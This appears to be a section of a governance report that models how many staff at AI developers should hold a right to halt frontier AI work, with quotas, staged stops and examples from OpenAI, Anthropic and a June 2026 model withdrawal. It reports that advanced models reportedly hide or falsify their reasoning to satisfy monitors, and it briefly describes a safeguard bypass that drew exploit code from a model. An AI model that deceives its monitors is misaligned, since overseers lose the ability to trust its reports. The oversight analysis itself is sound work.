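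The Polish case is still relevant because AI developers may give the right to stop work to many more people than an airline puts in a cockpit. If people as reluctant as the pilots in the earlier calculation decided independently, a group of ten would stop dangerous work only 14% of the time, but a group of 200 would stop it about 95% of the time. The larger group would also be more likely to stop good work by mistake, because any one of its members could do so.

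Some holders may not be reluctant to use the right. An employee who believes that nobody should be training frontier models has a reason to halt every run, whatever the tests show. Unlike a bribed deputy, she might be sincere, but a one-person rule would give her the same power to stop all work. Most of a developer's staff could therefore stay silent about specific dangers while one person stops everything.

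These comparisons suggest that ordinary staff with a right to stop work at AI developers are more likely to use it too rarely than too often, unless the group is very large or includes someone who opposes the work itself. The evidence is indirect, since no developer appears to have published how often its staff use such a right. Flight recorders capture unstable approaches even when neither pilot speaks up, so airlines know how many go-arounds their crews should have made. A developer that counted only halts would have no record of the warning signs that people noticed but didn't report.

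## How could halt rights at AI developers keep their protection with fewer mistaken stops?

As of late 2026, none of the leading AI developers appears to have given ordinary staff a right to halt frontier AI work. That power belongs to senior leaders, board committees and governments. Other employees can report concerns, but they depend on someone else to act on them.

### Who can halt AI work now

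OpenAI comes closest to a one-person rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning runs. Before such a run continues, the company wants structured safety documentation, ideally a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about the run's risks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 (Bu), describes the review. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

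Under the guidelines, the affected run also pauses automatically, without anyone exercising a halt right, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out decisions to stop or pause a job, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. If a dangerous run now continues for hours after an alert, the cause is more likely to be people acting slowly than a delay in the system.

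Most of the other powers belong to committees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before a model with critical capabilities becomes generally available, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

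Anthropic once pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. The company can still hold back work, and its leadership chose to do so when it delayed pretraining a model to improve security.

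| Holder | Work it can halt | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders who review safety cases at OpenAI | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | One leader |
| OpenAI's automatic pause | Runs with an unanswered priority alert | None |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Releases | One committee |
| Google DeepMind's governance body | General release of some models | One body |
| Anthropic's leadership | Training and releases | One company decision |
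| US Commerce Department | Access to models, through export controls | One department |
| Ordinary staff | Nothing | No halt right |

A committee counts as one holder here, but seven people who vote by majority are much less prone to the curse than seven people who each have a veto. A developer that gives a committee the power to halt work should therefore publish the committee's voting rule too.

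Under California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, developers may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting that the work poses a catastrophic danger, if they have good reason to believe it does. The law covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections don't let an employee stop a run, and a report can take weeks to have any effect, which is little use when a model is already misbehaving.

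Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. A rule that let any one employee halt a release would therefore probably block every release of these models, whether or not the doubters were right.

Both companies have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, a halt right that covered only releases would not apply to their most capable models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Ten holders of a halt right who all relied on the same false account would make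 the same mistake.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards because it is for the general public. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it halted access to both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

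Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the export controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The quota was one, meaning that one holder's objection was enough to cause a halt. Anthropic had judged the models safe enough to release, and a single outside holder disagreed.

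The alarm came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it. If those tests were sound, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and the long withdrawal was a mistaken stop.

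Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can check. The government also knew less on June 12 than Anthropic did two weeks later. Someone with a halt right who hears that a powerful new model's safeguards have been bypassed could reasonably call for a short stop while experts find out what the bypass can do. Nineteen days without access is harder to defend, particularly if a comparison with older models could have answered the main question much sooner.

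The stop led Anthropic to train a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests, which still inconveniences users slightly. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable capabilities remain available elsewhere. Halting one of many suppliers has the same weakness as caution by one developer in a race, since the others can continue.

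The order was aimed at foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, including people who used Mythos 5 for defensive security work. A halt right should let its holder stop the smallest piece of work that contains the danger, such as one feature or one group of users. The developer needs to build the controls for this before anyone raises an alarm.

Nobody outside the process can easily predict the next such order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's framework for frontier models voluntary in name only, and reports that officials finalized it in August without making it public. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes an involuntary system of prior approval. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is not even clear which models the framework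 covers. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the June order as evidence that everyone involved needs more stable regulation.

An official may also use this power for other aims. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Stopping a model to discipline its developer would reflect a conflict of aims, not an honest error. Published criteria for stopping a model might help prevent this, because other people could see whether the official had met them.

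### A stop that becomes harder to extend

A stop is more disruptive the longer it lasts, so longer stops can require more people to agree. Suppose ten people can each halt a training run for two days. If three of them call for a stop, it can last two weeks in total. If six do, they can extend it further.

The bell-curve model shows how often each stage would occur. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the ten holders make independent errors, use a threshold of zero, have all formed an opinion, report it honestly, and learn nothing new between stages.

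| Length of stop | Holders needed | Good work (V = +σ) | Bad work (V = −σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 1 | 82% | Almost always |
| Two weeks | 3 | 20% | All but 1 in 75,000 cases |
| Longer | 6 | 0.2% | 99% |

The design keeps most mistaken stops short and still halts bad work for a long time in almost every case. It does not reduce the number of false alarms, so someone still stops good work 82% of the time.

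Under the earlier cost assumptions, a two-day stop costs $82 million, a two-week stop about $370 million (including $280 million in delayed benefits), and a six-month stop $9.2 billion. If the longest stops last six months, the staged design costs an average of about $140 million for each good run, compared with about $7.6 billion for a one-person rule that led to six-month stops.

A flat quota of five for a six-month stop would be slightly cheaper, at about $115 million, but the run would continue until five people agreed. Under the staged design, the first person to see a danger can stop the run at once. This matters most when a model is already getting around its restrictions, because the other nine may not have opened the log yet, and a vote would have to wait until enough of them had read it.

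Requiring six votes is also defensible for the last stage. By the best-quota formula, with 5% of runs dangerous, six votes are best when continuing by mistake is between about 0.7 and 19 times as bad as stopping by mistake. In the earlier example, this ratio was 2.8 for a six-month stop if a dangerous run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. A developer that puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 has a ratio of 370 and should require five votes.

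The drawback of the higher quota is that about 1 in 80 bad runs restarts after two weeks because fewer than six people object. In practice the group should have learned something by then, and a good investigation would lower that figure. Merely waiting out the two weeks would not.

### Where the design breaks down

Those figures rest on generous assumptions. The next table relaxes them one at a time, except in one row that combines optimism with shared error.

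| Ten holders | Good work: any stop | Good work: over two weeks | Bad work: at least two weeks | Bad work: over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 82% | 0.2% | Almost always | 99% |
| Half the error variance in common | 54% | 8% | 97% | 89% |
| Everyone too optimistic by σ | 21% | Almost never | 95% | 38% |
| Too optimistic by σ, half the variance in common | 13% | 0.3% | 73% | 45% |
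| Alarmed holders speak up half the time | 56% | 0.004% | 86% | 20% |
| Errors twice as large | 98% | 5% | 99.8% | 83% |

#### Optimism

Shared optimism badly weakens the last stage but hardly affects the first. If everyone overrates the work by σ, someone will still almost certainly object to bad work, but six people may not, and the group extends the stop past two weeks only 38% of the time.

The two-day stop keeps most of the one-person rule's ability to correct for an optimistic workforce, but only for two days. To make the protection last, the developer has to use that time to replace opinions with evidence. If the investigation shows that the test result was real, the optimists should change their minds. If it finds nothing either way, the run will probably restart, even though the person who called the stop may have been right.

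#### Fear of speaking up

Fear of speaking up does even more damage. If each alarmed holder speaks up only half the time, the group halts bad work for more than two weeks in 20% of cases. The first stage still works because somebody usually speaks up, but the last stage needs six people to do so on the same run.

When fear and optimism occur together, each holder objects to bad work only a quarter of the time, and the long stop happens in about 2% of cases. A developer could never notice this problem, because its records would show a few short stops that colleagues declined to extend.

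Secret votes would help at the second and third stages. The person who calls the first stop usually has to explain why, but nobody needs to know which colleagues voted to extend it. Managers could see the total and the reasons without the names. With only three votes, people may still guess who voted to extend.

A developer can also lower the last quota. If holders speak up half the time, a quota of four instead of six stops bad work for more than two weeks 67% of the time, up from 20%, and stops good work for that long only 0.6% of the time. But if holders later become less afraid to speak up, the lower quota will stop good work for that long about 6% of the time. A developer should therefore check how often holders speak up before it sets the quota, and check again after it changes anything that affects their willingness to do so.

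#### The two-day deadline

Two days is not long to understand a strange result. If haste doubles everyone's typical error, someone stops good work 98% of the time, and three people vote to extend the stop 64% of the time. Short stops then become routine, and many of the longer ones are mistaken. Haste should affect the final vote less, because people will have had two weeks to improve their estimates.

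Holders may also be busy or asleep. If five of the ten can review the evidence before the deadline, at least three will vote to extend a stop on bad work 97% of the time. If only three can, all three must vote to extend it, which happens 60% of the time. A manager who wanted the run to restart could therefore make an extension less likely by giving the holders other work.

The simplest protection is to keep the stop in force until at least five holders have reviewed it. OpenAI's automatic pause follows the same logic, since an unanswered alert stops the run. However, slow reviews prolong mistaken stops, so the developer needs enough reviewers on call, including at weekends.

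Even if each stop expires after two days, an employee who thinks nobody should train frontier models could call another as soon as the first one ends. Requiring each holder to have new evidence before calling a second stop on the same run would prevent this, but it would also silence someone whose colleagues had ignored a correct first warning. That person should at least be able to take the case to a board committee or an outside reviewer.

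### Making the alarms more accurate

Expiring stops and rising quotas limit the harm from a false alarm. Other rules are meant to prevent false alarms, but each reduces protection somewhat. The table compares three of them with the plain one-person rule. "Shared" means half of each holder's error variance is common to all holders.

| Rule | Stop good work | Miss bad work | Stop good work (shared) | Miss bad work (shared) |
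|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, any one can stop | 82% | 1 in 100 million | 54% | 1 in 200 |
| Ten people, average of private estimates | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,300 | 9% | 9% |
| Ten people, stronger evidence required | 50% | 1 in 130,000 | 31% | 1 in 40 |
| Three people, any one can stop | 40% | 1 in 250 | 32% | 1 in 30 |

#### Private estimates before anyone acts

Under one rule, each holder of a halt right writes down an estimate before seeing anyone else's, and the group then compares them. This directly addresses the unilateralist's curse because the decision no longer depends on the most extreme estimate.

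Averaging works very well when people's errors are independent, but when they share errors, the group misses bad work 9% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the one-person rule. Averaging can also hide an estimate based on better evidence, such as a log that only one person has opened. The group should therefore discuss outlying estimates before averaging, and ask the people who made them what they have seen.

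This takes an hour or a day, so it suits the decision to extend a stop but is too slow for the first few minutes after an alert.

#### A stated reason and evidence

Developers could also require a holder to state what she saw, why it suggests danger and what finding would change her mind. This discourages stops based on vague unease or a private quarrel, and it gives investigators somewhere to start. In the model, the requirement works like a stricter threshold. If holders write up a concern only when their estimate is below −σ/2, the chance of stopping good work falls from 82% to 50%, and the chance of missing bad work rises to about 1 in 130,000 with independent errors, or 1 in 40 with shared ones.

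If people must give reasons for a halt, those most likely to stay silent are the ones with a real suspicion they can't yet put into words. An experienced engineer, for example, may notice that a training log looks wrong before she can say why. A sentence or two should therefore be enough for a two-day stop, while longer stops should require a fuller explanation.

After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring *jailbreaks*, techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would have scored very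 low on the first criterion.

A standard like this makes holders' estimates differ less, since two people who disagree about the overall danger may still agree about what a weaker model can do. But any flaw in the standard would then affect all their estimates. The standard also covers only misuse by outsiders, so a run in which the model itself is behaving strangely would need different questions.

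#### Fast independent review

A reviewer who wasn't involved in the run could check the alarm and end the stop early if it was false. By the earlier figures, each day saved is worth about $26 million in compute, staff time and benefits.

The reviewer might lift a stop that should have stayed. If she is as accurate as the holders and makes independent errors, she would end 84% of mistaken stops but also 16% of correct ones, which is far too many when the danger is serious. If two such reviewers both have to agree, they would end 71% of mistaken stops and only 2.5% of correct ones. That seems a much better trade-off, even though more good work would have to wait for the deadline.

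Outsiders are useful mainly because they are less likely to share the staff's errors, but bringing them in after an alarm would be slow, since they would need access to confidential systems. OpenAI has begun to solve this problem. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, describes assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce who work on site in a secure environment and evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include conflict-of-interest disclosures and a process for resolving disputes. Such assessors would at least be close enough to rule on a stop within two days, though that is a different job from assessing a model, and a company would have to decide separately whether to give them that power.

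#### A small panel

Giving the right to halt work to three people instead of ten cuts the chance of stopping good work from 82% to 40%. A panel of three is easy to set up, and none of its members can assume that somebody else will speak. But it gives much less protection. When members tend to make the same errors, the panel misses about 1 bad run in 30, while the group of ten would miss 1 in 200.

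The table also shows that three people with an ordinary threshold perform much like ten people with a stricter one when errors are shared. The ten make slightly fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the difference is small enough that other factors should decide between the two groups. Three people with different jobs and different evidence are probably a better choice than ten who all read the same dashboard.

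### OpenAI's veto and the objections to binding halts

OpenAI's guidelines are the most specific published plan for personal halt rights at a frontier developer. They describe a small panel on which any one member can halt the work. Suppose the panel had three typical members who shared half their error variance, and let σ be the standard deviation of one member's error. They would veto about a third of good runs worth +σ and pass 1 in 30 bad runs worth −σ. If all three also overrated the work by σ, they would pass a quarter of the bad runs.

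Senior leaders may well be optimistic in this way, since at least one of them runs the research under review. OpenAI plans to make the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and to count this in their performance reviews. That gives a research chief a personal reason to take danger seriously, but it could also give her a reason to avoid calling a borderline event an incident.

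The dissent report addresses part of the problem well, because it gives leaders an independent estimate of the risk before they decide and requires the training team to reply to objections. Its value depends on who writes it. A junior member of the same group, who will need the team leader's support for a promotion, is likely to find less serious flaws than an outsider would.

The plan leaves out the people who watch a run daily. Bu reports that OpenAI wants a plan for immediately pausing all related runs when somebody finds a new problem that could undermine a safety case, such as a security flaw. An engineer who found the flaw would still need someone else to act on it. Letting her call a two-day stop herself, with the senior panel deciding whether to extend it, would add protection where the leaders know least. The developer would have to limit how many engineers have this right, or require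 stronger evidence as their number grows.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the version published in April 2026, generally approves of the update but finds the governance section thin. It also criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside. A committee that can block a release gives little protection if all its members answer to the executive who wants to launch.

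Anthropic's decision to give up its earlier pledge raises doubts about binding any developer to halt. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote that the new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive argued unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original commitment covered both development and deployment, so keeping it could have meant a very long halt.

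That objection is serious for a six-month stop, which could erase a company's lead. It is much weaker for a two-day stop, which uses up about 2% of a three-month lead and ends unless colleagues find a reason to continue it. A company could therefore refuse to bind itself to long unilateral halts and still let its engineers call short ones. It would find it harder to decide who should cast the deciding votes when a short stop has revealed a real problem and a rival is close behind. Executives and directors know the most about the competition, but Mills's sources describe them as out of touch with the severity of the risks.
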